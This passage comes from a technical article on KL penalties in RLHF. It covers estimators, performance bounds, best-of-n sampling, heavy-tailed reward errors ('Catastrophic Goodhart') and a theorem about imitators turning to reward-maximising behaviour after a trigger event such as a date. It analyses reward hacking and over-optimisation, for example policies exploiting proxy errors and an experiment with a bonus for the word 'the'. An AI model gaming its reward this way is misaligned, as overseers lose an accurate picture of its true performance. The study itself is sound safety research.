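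They did find a difference in accuracy. With $\beta=0.05$, the Qwen model's scores with K1 in the reward were on average 6% higher, in relative terms, than with K3 in the loss on mathematics benchmarks, and 19% higher on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. The Llama model gained 16% and 4% respectively. They conclude that K1 in the reward should be the default. The theoretical case for it is clear, but the size of the measured advantage is harder to interpret, because the two set-ups penalise different divergences. The same $\beta$ therefore need not restrain the policy equally, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave better scores with both.

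When the samples come from an older version of the policy, none of the four combinations has an unbiased gradient. Shah and colleagues nevertheless found the same pattern in asynchronous training, where sampling and updating run in parallel. In their tests on arithmetic puzzles with Qwen3-4B, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty. Developers introduced the penalty to protect against errors in the reward, but it can thus also help with stale samples, which the trust region usually handles.

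### One objective for both restraints

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, propose to merge the two restraints. They argue that PPO confines each update to policies that are close to both the reference model and the current policy, and that fewer and fewer policies satisfy both conditions as training moves away from the reference model. Their objective replaces the two separate conditions with a weighted penalty:

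$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)]-\beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy, which generates the samples, $A$ is the advantage of a whole output, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. As with several reference models, the two penalties amount to one towards a weighted geometric mean, and the optimum of each round is

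$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A(x,y)/\beta}.$$

He and colleagues say that this moving target gives better access to high-reward outputs that the reference model rarely produces. But if we apply the formula repeatedly, and each round reaches its optimum, the policy converges to

$$\pi_\infty(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)}.$$

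This is the optimum of the ordinary penalty with coefficient $\alpha\beta$. In the three-answer example with $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the hack's share is 27% after the first round and approaches 91% in later rounds, which is its share under an ordinary penalty with $\beta=0.5$. Merging the restraints thus makes the approach more gradual, but an ordinary penalty with a smaller coefficient could reach the same policies. With $\alpha=0$, nothing limits how far the policy can drift from the reference model.

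Any advantage must therefore come from how well training approaches the optimum. He and colleagues found an advantage in their first experiment, which compared PPO with two merged versions on a task that rewards helpful answers. A larger language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged the results on 1,000 test prompts.

| Version | Mean reward | Wins against the reference model | Wins against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
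| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Merged penalty, no clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Merged penalty with clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

The merged versions also earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence from the reference model, and the gap widened as the divergence grew. Most of the improvement remained without clipping, so on this task a penalty towards the current policy could largely replace it. He et al. then drop PPO altogether. Their final algorithm trains the model to imitate its own samples, weighting each one by $(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_t)^{\alpha}\,e^{A/\beta}$. A response therefore counts for more if it scores well and for less if it is much more likely under the current policy than under the reference model.

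## How much performance a KL budget can cost

Suppose a trained policy lies $K$ nats from the reference model and nobody has measured its true reward. The performance bounds limit how far that reward could have fallen during training. They hold for every policy within $K$ nats, whatever algorithm or proxy reward produced it. This makes them easy to apply but also weak, because they must cover a policy that uses its whole KL budget to make the worst outputs more common.

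### The square-root bound

From the derivation of the optimal policy, the penalised objective is at most $\beta\log Z$. Dividing by $\beta$ and writing $h$ for $r/\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{h}\big].$$

This inequality holds for any function $h$ of the output and becomes an equality when $\pi$ is the reference model reweighted by $e^h$. It is one form of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this formula to bound the effect of fine-tuning on a reward.

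Let $m$ be the reference model's mean reward, and choose $h=\lambda(r-m)$ for some positive $\lambda$. The last term then depends on how often the reference model's rewards fall far from their mean. Mroueh assumes that they are *sub-Gaussian*, which means that for some $\sigma$ and every $\lambda$, positive or negative,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda(r-m)}\big]\le\tfrac12\lambda^2\sigma^2.$$

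A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this with equality. Substituting and dividing by $\lambda$ limits the gain in mean reward to $K/\lambda+\lambda\sigma^2/2$, which is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. The same steps with $-r$ in place of $r$ limit the loss, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\big|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

The bound allows the mean reward to rise or fall by up to $1.41\sigma$ at 1 nat and $4.47\sigma$ at 10 nats. Permitting more divergence so that the proxy reward can rise further also lets the true reward fall further, according to the same formula.

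Mroueh cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) in which the proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. He explains this curve as an upper bound for any algorithm, as long as the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model.

For rewards between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most ½, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{K/2}$. This is Pinsker's inequality again, and it is vacuous once $K$ reaches 2 nats. Mroueh considers bounded rewards unrealistic because a reward model's last layer can output any number. That objection applies to the proxy reward, but the true reward may well have a natural scale from 0 to 1, such as the probability that an answer is correct. In that case, ½ is a safe value of $\sigma$ even though nobody has observed the true reward.

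### The exact bound for rewards between 0 and 1

Pinsker's inequality does not use the reference model's score $p$, which developers can often estimate. Let $q$ be the policy's score. Suppose that after each output we flip a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the output's true reward. The overall probability of heads is then $p$ under the reference model and $q$ under the policy.

The KL divergence for the output and coin together is $K$, because once the output is known, the coin behaves the same way under both models. The chain rule also lets us count the coin first. The total is then the divergence between the two coins plus a remainder that cannot be negative, so

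$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;K.$$

The smallest $q$ that satisfies this inequality is the worst possible score. No tighter bound follows from $p$ and $K$ alone, because a policy can reach this limit. If every output either succeeds or fails, a policy reaches it by raising the total share of failures while keeping the relative frequencies among successes and among failures unchanged.

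From a reference score of 0.9, one nat permits a fall to about 0.31, since $0.31\log\tfrac{0.31}{0.9}+0.69\log\tfrac{0.69}{0.1}=-0.33+1.33=1.00$. Pinsker's inequality permits a fall to 0.19.

| KL (nats) | Lowest score from 0.9, Pinsker | Lowest score from 0.9, exact | Lowest score from 0.99, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
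| 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact bound stops limiting the loss once the KL budget reaches $\log\tfrac{1}{1-p}$ nats, where $p$ is the reference policy's score, because a policy at that distance can fail every time. This threshold is 2.3 nats for a reference score of 0.9 and 4.6 nats for 0.99.

The same formula limits how common a rare output can become. If an output starts with a probability of one in a million, the left-hand side is approximately $13.8\,q$ minus the entropy of the coin, which is at most 0.69. The output's probability can then reach about 9.5% with 1 nat, 41% with 5 nats (because $13.8\times0.41-0.68\approx5$), and 76% with 10 nats.

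The bound also holds when $K$, $p$ and $q$ are averages over prompts, but it then bounds only the average score. A mean divergence of 0.1 nats could come from 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the others. The bound also does not cover prompts outside the set on which the developer measured the divergence. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the loss of earlier abilities tracks the KL divergence from the base model measured on the new task. This regularity is useful, but it does not follow from the theorem, which would require the divergence on the old tasks.

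### Divergences in actual training runs

Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats in one experiment and 10 in another. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured 6.76 nats for a GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that most of its fine-tuning settings stayed within 0.3 nats per token. A run at that upper limit would accumulate 30 nats over 100 tokens.

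A policy with a KL divergence of $K$ nats from the reference can fail every time if the reference's failure rate is at least $e^{-K}$. The table shows $e^{-K}$ for each run.

| Run | KL (nats) | Smallest failure rate that could become 100% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, vivid descriptions | 6 | 1 in 400 |
| GPT-2, positive film reviews | 6.76 | 1 in 860 |
| GPT-2, positive continuations | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
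| 0.3 nats per token for 100 tokens | 30 | 1 in 10 trillion |

For any ordinary measure of quality, then, the bound is vacuous in all of these runs.

The KL divergence over a whole response can be large even when training changes the token distributions in few places, as it does in recent reasoning models. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training with automatic checks. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that never exceeds $\log 2$, was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. In a response of 5,000 tokens, the remaining 2% is 100 positions, and a KL divergence of 0.1 nats at each would total 10 nats. Those few positions also matter a great deal for accuracy, which fell back to the base model's level when the researchers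 replaced a small share of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices.

The measured value of $K$ may be wrong. Amini and colleagues applied the K3 estimator to whole outputs and got an average of 6.28 nats instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation about 16 times that of the plain log-ratio. They attribute the bias to numerical instability when the policy samples an output that was far more likely under the reference model. Their estimator calculates the exact divergence over the vocabulary at each sampled position and sums the results. It is unbiased and reduced the standard deviation by about a third.

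Even an accurate value of $K$ is not enough to determine how much performance a run has lost. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes with an entropy bonus and no reference model. At similar divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely, but the smaller and larger models did not immediately collapse.

### What the penalty coefficient guarantees

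Can a developer rely on $\beta$ without measuring the divergence? Training starts at the reference model, where the penalty is zero and the penalised objective equals the mean proxy reward. If training has not lowered this objective, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta K\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r],\qquad\text{so}\qquad K\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}.$$

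If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, the proxy reward can rise by at most 1, so $K$ is at most $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.05$, $K$ can be as large as 20 nats, which makes Pinsker's inequality vacuous. The exact bound is also vacuous unless the reference model fails less than once in 485 million outputs.

The bound of $1/\beta$ is somewhat pessimistic. For $\beta=0.05$ it is 20 nats, but the divergence at the exact optimum is at most 16 nats, reached when the reference model earns the full reward about four times in 100 million. Knowing the actual gain in proxy reward tightens the bound more. If the proxy reward rose from 0.4 to 0.7, the divergence is at most 6 nats, though that still permits the true reward to fall from 0.9 to zero.

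Developers commonly use coefficients of this size or smaller. *ARMOR* (2026) treats values up to 0.1 as standard. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) chose values between 0.005 and 0.1 for four models. Its learned rewards have no fixed range, so even the $1/\beta$ guarantee does not apply. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which the task reward rises while the divergence from the reference model keeps growing and held-out scores fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001. For rewards between 0 and 1, that value guarantees only that the divergence stays below 1,000 nats.

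Actual divergences can be far lower. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, also used 0.001 when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, and they suggest that these runs stayed in a low-KL regime. They also point out that popular training code penalises the divergence at each token but ignores the token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, so it does not follow the gradient of the penalised objective. That objective could therefore end up below its starting value, and the guarantee would then not apply.

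A much larger $\beta$ would give a meaningful guarantee but prevent most of the improvement. With $\beta=1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy is never more than about 0.12 nats from the starting model, so a true reward of 0.9 could fall no lower than 0.72. But a model that passes an automatic check half the time could improve only to passing 73% of the time.

### Policies that reach the square-root bound

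Suppose the proxy reward has a normal distribution under the reference model, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Reweighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts this distribution upwards by $s^2/\beta$ and leaves its width unchanged. The optimal policy changes an output's probability only according to its proxy reward, so its KL divergence from the reference model equals the divergence between the two normal distributions:

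$$K=\frac{(s^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2}=\frac{s^2}{2\beta^2},\qquad\text{and the gain is}\qquad\frac{s^2}{\beta}=s\sqrt{2K}.$$

Under optimal training, the proxy reward therefore meets the square-root bound exactly at every $\beta$. The formula also shows how little $\beta$ restrains an unbounded reward. With Ziegler and colleagues' settings, $s=1$ and $\beta=0.03$, the optimal policy for a normally distributed reward would have a KL divergence of 556 nats from the reference model.

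The true reward $r^*$ behaves differently. Suppose that it and the proxy are jointly normal, with correlation $\rho$, and that $r^*$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. We can split $r^*$ into a part proportional to the proxy and a part independent of it. Optimising the proxy shifts the first part and leaves the average of the second unchanged, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]=\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

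If the proxy and the true reward have correlation $\rho=0.5$, the true reward rises by half the maximum. If they are uncorrelated, it stays the same. The worst case, a fall of the full $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, occurs only at $\rho=-1$, where the proxy ranks outputs in exactly the reverse order of their true reward.

In this model, if the proxy has any positive correlation with the true reward, the true reward keeps rising as the divergence grows, so over-optimisation never occurs. Real proxies do not behave this way. A proxy can agree with the true reward on typical outputs but rank the few highest-scoring ones in the opposite order, and a single correlation cannot describe both patterns.

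### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It needs no training, and a simple formula gives its approximate KL divergence, so researchers often compare it with reward fine-tuning.

To derive the formula, give each output a rank $u$, the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. If ties are negligible, the ranks of the reference model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ ranks has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ under this density is $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

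$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(nu^{n-1})\big]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=64$ this is $4.16-0.98=3.17$ nats. The value passes 2 nats at $n=20$, where Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs with different rewards. As $n$ grows, the better output becomes almost certain and the divergence approaches $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit.

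Beirami and colleagues also bound the formula's error. If every output has a different reward and none has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n=64$, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats if no output has a probability above about 1 in 80,000. Long answers to open questions usually meet this condition, but short factual answers do not. When the researchers asked Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula's value was much too high even at about 20 samples.

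Ties have the same effect as repeated outputs. If the reward comes from an automatic check that half the answers pass, best-of-$n$ can at most discard the failing half, so its divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, even if no two answers are alike. Comparisons that rely on the formula can therefore overstate best-of-$n$'s divergence and understate its reward gain per nat. Mroueh extends the upper bound to rewards with ties, assuming that selection does not change the distribution of outputs within each reward level.

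Best-of-$n$ also shows how loose the KL bound can be, because the bound ignores how a policy redistributes probability. Suppose the reference model produces a harmful output once in a thousand tries, and the proxy gives that output the highest score. Best-of-64 returns it only if it appears among the 64 samples, which happens 6.2% of the time. A general policy with the same KL budget, 3.17 nats, could produce it 56% of the time. Best-of-64 can multiply an output's probability by at most 64, while the general policy multiplies this one by about 560.

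### From proxy reward to true reward

None of these bounds on the true reward uses the fact that the proxy resembles it. Mroueh tries to carry the gain in one over to the other. Let $d=r-r^*$ be the proxy's error, let $\pi$ be the optimal policy for the proxy, and let $\pi^{\circ}$ be the optimal policy for the true reward at the same $\beta$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\circ}}\Big[e^{(d-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[d])/\beta}\Big].$$

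The proof evaluates $\pi$ under two KL-penalised objectives, one with the proxy reward and one with the true reward $r^*$. The policy $\pi$ maximises the first, reaching $\beta\log Z$, and its value under the second is at most the maximum for $r^*$. Subtracting one value of $\pi$ from the other cancels the KL penalties and leaves the error term.

Mroueh then assumes that the last term, the penalty for overestimation, is at least a fixed multiple $c$ of $K^{\circ}$, the KL divergence from $\pi^{\circ}$ to the reference model. With a sub-Gaussian proxy, the gain in true reward is then at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}-cK^{\circ}$. He offers this bound to explain measured curves in which the true reward rises and then falls. The explanation is incomplete because he assumes from the start that the proxy overestimates more as policies move away from the reference model, and nobody can check this assumption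 without knowing the true reward. A decrease in the upper bound on the gain also does not prove that the true reward falls, unless the bound drops below zero.

Mroueh's first inequality is loose in the three-answer programming example. At $\beta=0.5$, it limits the rise in mean true reward to 2.21. The reference model's mean is 0.29 and no answer has a true reward above 1, so the largest possible rise is 0.71. The mean actually falls by 0.22.

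His second result, for best-of-$n$, assumes that the proxy is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on any output. The gain in true reward is then at most the square-root ceiling plus $2\varepsilon$ times a bound on the total variation, and that bound is 0.92 for $n=64$. The same assumption limits the loss for any policy, because the true reward rises by at least the proxy's gain minus $2\varepsilon$ times the total variation. But $\varepsilon$ must be at least as large as the proxy's largest error, and reward hacking exploits the outputs where the error is large. In the three-answer example, $\varepsilon$ is 4 because of a hack that the reference model produces once in a hundred tries.

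A floor that takes rarity into account comes from applying the square-root bound to the error itself. If $d$ is sub-Gaussian under the reference model with scale $\sigma_d$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]\;\ge\;\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\big)-\sigma_d\sqrt{2K}.$$

For a normally distributed proxy with standard deviation $s$, the optimal policy at KL divergence $K$ gains $s\sqrt{2K}$ in proxy reward. The true reward therefore rises at every divergence if $\sigma_d$ is smaller than $s$.

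$\sigma_d$ is hard to find. In the example, the error has a standard deviation of 0.40 under the reference model. If we used that figure for $\sigma_d$ at $\beta=0.5$, the bound would imply that the true reward rises by at least 2.3. But the smallest value that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 1.31, more than three times the standard deviation. With this value, the bound allows the true reward to fall by at most 0.28, which is close to the actual fall of 0.22.

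A developer who checked 100 outputs from the reference model would have a 37% chance of seeing no hack, in which case they would estimate the error as zero. If the errors have heavy enough tails, no finite $\sigma_d$ exists and this floor no longer applies.

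## Reward errors that a small KL divergence does not contain

The square-root bound holds only if very large rewards are extremely rare under the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that without this condition, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero while its true reward stays where it started. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a different weakness. The reference model only imitates the people whose behaviour developers trust, and in unfamiliar situations it does not rule out actions that those people would never take.

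### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, $r=r^*+d$. They assume that, under the reference model, the error is *heavy-tailed* and the true reward is not, which makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed too. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{at}\,\Pr(d>t)$ grows without limit for every positive $a$. A distribution whose tail probability falls like $1/t^2$ is heavy-tailed, but normal and exponential distributions are not.

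The square-root bound does not apply here, because its derivation assumes that the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ under the reference model is finite. With a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite for every positive $\lambda$. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ of the optimal policy is infinite for the same reason, and the penalised objective has no maximum at any $\beta$.

To show that such policies exist, Kwa and colleagues construct them. Choose a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of outputs that score above it to $c/t$, without changing their relative probabilities. Scale down all other outputs to make room. The high-scoring outputs then contribute at least $c$ to the mean reward, and the KL divergence is at most about

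$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(r>t)}.$$

As $t$ grows, the first factor shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The logarithm grows more slowly than $t$ because the tail is heavy, so the product approaches zero.

### A power-law example

Suppose the proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for every $t$ above 1. Its mean is 2, and it exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million outputs. A policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand has a KL divergence of

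$$0.001\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}}+0.999\log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}}=0.0115-0.0010=0.0105\text{ nats}.$$

Each of these outputs scores more than 10,000, so together they add at least 10 to the mean. Their average score is 20,000, so the mean rises from 2 to 22.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, reference model | Chance of exceeding it, policy | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
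| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.0027 |

The policy in the last row gains a thousand times more than the one in the second row, at a quarter of the divergence.

For a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1, raising the chance of exceeding 5 from about 3 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 uses a similar amount of KL divergence, 0.007 nats, but adds only 0.005 to the mean.

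### What happens to the true reward

These calculations about distributions of reward also apply to language models, even though training adjusts token probabilities. The reward depends only on the finished text, and each text corresponds to exactly one sequence of tokens, so every reweighting of whole outputs is the output distribution of some policy.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its mean under the policy must approach its mean under the reference model as the KL divergence approaches zero. In the example with the 10,000 threshold, the policy differs from the reference model in about one output in a thousand, so if the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its mean can change by at most about 0.001.

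"Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing. Serious harm would require rare outputs whose true reward is as extreme as their proxy reward, but negative. The researchers discuss this case in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, their post on the forum LessWrong. They say that if the true reward is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence essentially doesn't restrict the mean true reward, which could rise or fall without limit.

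### Light-tailed, independent errors

The outcome is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which splits into two factors:

$$e^{r/\beta}=e^{r^*/\beta}\,e^{d/\beta}.$$

Under independence, the second factor does not affect the distribution of the true reward. The policy therefore earns the same true reward as a policy trained on the true reward with the same $\beta$. If the true reward has no upper limit, its mean grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

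Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for all light-tailed errors, but it needs a slightly stronger condition. If the error has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average of $e^{d/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$ of 1 or less, and no optimal policy exists. The theorem holds for errors with tails thinner than every exponential, such as normally distributed errors.

They also simulated best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 65,536 samples, drawing the true reward and the error independently. The true reward's standard deviation was twice the error's. With normally distributed errors, the selected outputs' true reward rose over the whole range of $n$. With most of the heavier-tailed errors, it peaked between 100 and 1,000 samples and then declined. So a proxy can be mostly accurate on ordinary outputs and still select for error when $n$ is large enough.

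Independence is a demanding assumption, and a weaker one that sounds sufficient is not. Suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then unbiased at every level of true reward. But its highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with lucky errors, so hard optimisation cannot raise the mean true reward above 1. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, give a limit of 0. The correct limit is 1, because outputs at the top of the middle range need slightly less luck.)

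Real reward models do not appear to have light-tailed, independent errors. Such errors would have prevented the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that outputs with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

### Tests on two reward models

To test whether the errors of actual reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards, because nobody can observe the errors directly. A heavy tail in the error would normally show up in the reward, so a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error. They tested a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha.

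| Reward model | Texts scored | Distribution of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | close to normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | heavier than normal; ambiguous |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, written by Llama 7B-chat | close to normal, with a longer tail of low scores |

The last row is the most relevant because its texts come from a language model that could serve as a reference model. It shows no sign of a heavy upper tail. Samples of this size would probably reveal a smooth power law, because the largest of 16,000 draws from the $1/t^2$ distribution is typically above 100, although the mean is 2. But if an isolated flaw gave one output in a million an enormous reward, 16,000 samples would have a 98% chance of containing no such output.

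The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring texts with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise a score and is better known for finding prompts that defeat safety training. The best text it found for Starling scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time and otherwise matched the Llama model would have a KL divergence of

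$$0.01\times(1339.70-4.61)=13.35\text{ nats}.$$

Kwa and colleagues report that its mean reward would rise by 0.0257, but their calculation, $0.01\times(2.2377-0.3329)$, gives 0.019. They may have dropped a minus sign, since a mean of −0.3329 for the Llama model would give 0.0257. Either gain is tiny for such a large divergence, whereas the heavy-tail theorem describes a large gain at a small divergence. They did not search all possible texts, and a stronger method might find higher scores.

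### Whether training would find such policies

A heavy-tailed distribution is, by definition, unbounded. A model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward is bounded. Kwa and colleagues argue that a finite distribution can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

Suppose the reward in the power-law example is capped at 1,000,000, which the reference model earns once in $10^{12}$ outputs. A policy that always earned the maximum would lie 27.6 nats from the reference model. With $\beta=1$, its penalised objective would be 999,972, compared with about 22 for the policy at 0.0105 nats. Successful training with a fixed penalty would therefore move the policy far from the reference model, and anyone monitoring the KL divergence would notice. Kwa and colleagues likewise expect that both the reward and the divergence would usually grow,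 in which case the true reward might grow too.

They are more pessimistic about limiting the KL divergence, or using a controller to keep it near a target. With a limit of 10 nats, a policy in the capped example could get the maximum reward about 39% of the time. A fixed penalty gives the same policy when $\beta$ is about 37,000. With that $\beta$, one extra unit of reward makes an ordinary output only 0.003% more likely, so nearly all of the allowed divergence is used on the extreme outputs and almost none on improving the rest.

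Developers can avoid the problem by clipping the proxy reward to a narrow range. This prevents a policy from gaining much reward at almost no divergence. It does not prevent ordinary reward hacking, since a reward of only 4 was enough to cause it in the three-answer programming example. Clipping can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipped rewards would give it no incentive to distinguish very large gains or losses from even larger ones.

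A reader of the LessWrong post objected that training must sample the extreme outputs before it can learn them, and that their rewards would be obvious outliers. A run that draws a million samples from the reference model has only a 1% chance of including an output that occurs once in 100 million, which supports the objection. The researchers had written that it could be impossible to distinguish such a policy from the reference model by its actions, and they changed "impossible" to "difficult". They remain concerned about future training methods that optimise better and that people cannot inspect.

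They did produce a failure of this kind by building the error into the reward. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO on a proxy reward, which was a reward model's score, treated as the true reward, plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted $\beta$ towards a KL target of 0.5. The proxy reward passed one billion, and the sample they print from late in training is dominated by "the". If that sample is typical, the policy was very far from the reference model. The run therefore shows that a huge reward can overwhelm a slowly adjusting penalty, but not that training finds the policies in the theorem, whose KL divergence from the reference model is very small.

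Another remedy is to use a divergence that penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove finite limits on the reward gain for a family of such divergences, including a close relative of chi-squared. Their assumptions exclude tails as heavy as $1/t^2$.

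### An imitator in unfamiliar situations

The heavy-tail argument takes the reference model as given, whereas Cohen and colleagues ask whether a policy close to that model is also close to the humans the model imitates. Pretraining on human text keeps the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model small, and the penalty limits the divergence from the policy to the model. Neither limits the divergence from the policy to the human distribution.

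If an imitator takes some action once in a thousand times and the trusted person it imitates never takes it, the person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes that action.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses Bayes' rule to weigh every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave. A hypothesis that takes $\ell$ bits to write as a program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The proof has four steps.

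1. Take any hypothesis that fits the observed behaviour, and pick an event that has never happened but has a short description, such as the date reaching 2030.
2. Form a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until the event and afterwards takes whatever actions earn nearly the highest possible proxy reward. The extra instructions add $\Delta$ bits to the program.
3. Both hypotheses have predicted the past equally well, so the evidence cannot change their relative weight. The second keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
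4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its prediction to reward-maximising behaviour. A policy that behaves this way has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats.

The extra instructions add to the KL divergence only once, however long the policy continues. If they took 800 bits, they would add 555 nats. That is far more than the total divergence of the early fine-tuning runs, but it averages less than 0.0006 nats per token over a million tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence instead of the average per token.

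More data about the trusted people hardly helps. It rules out hypotheses tied to events that have already happened, but new events with short descriptions keep occurring. The researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

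The theorem gives reason to consider the KL limit weak only if reward-maximising behaviour is both dangerous and simple to describe. It also concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can compute. Actual language models may assign such behaviour a much higher or lower probability than that imitator does, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

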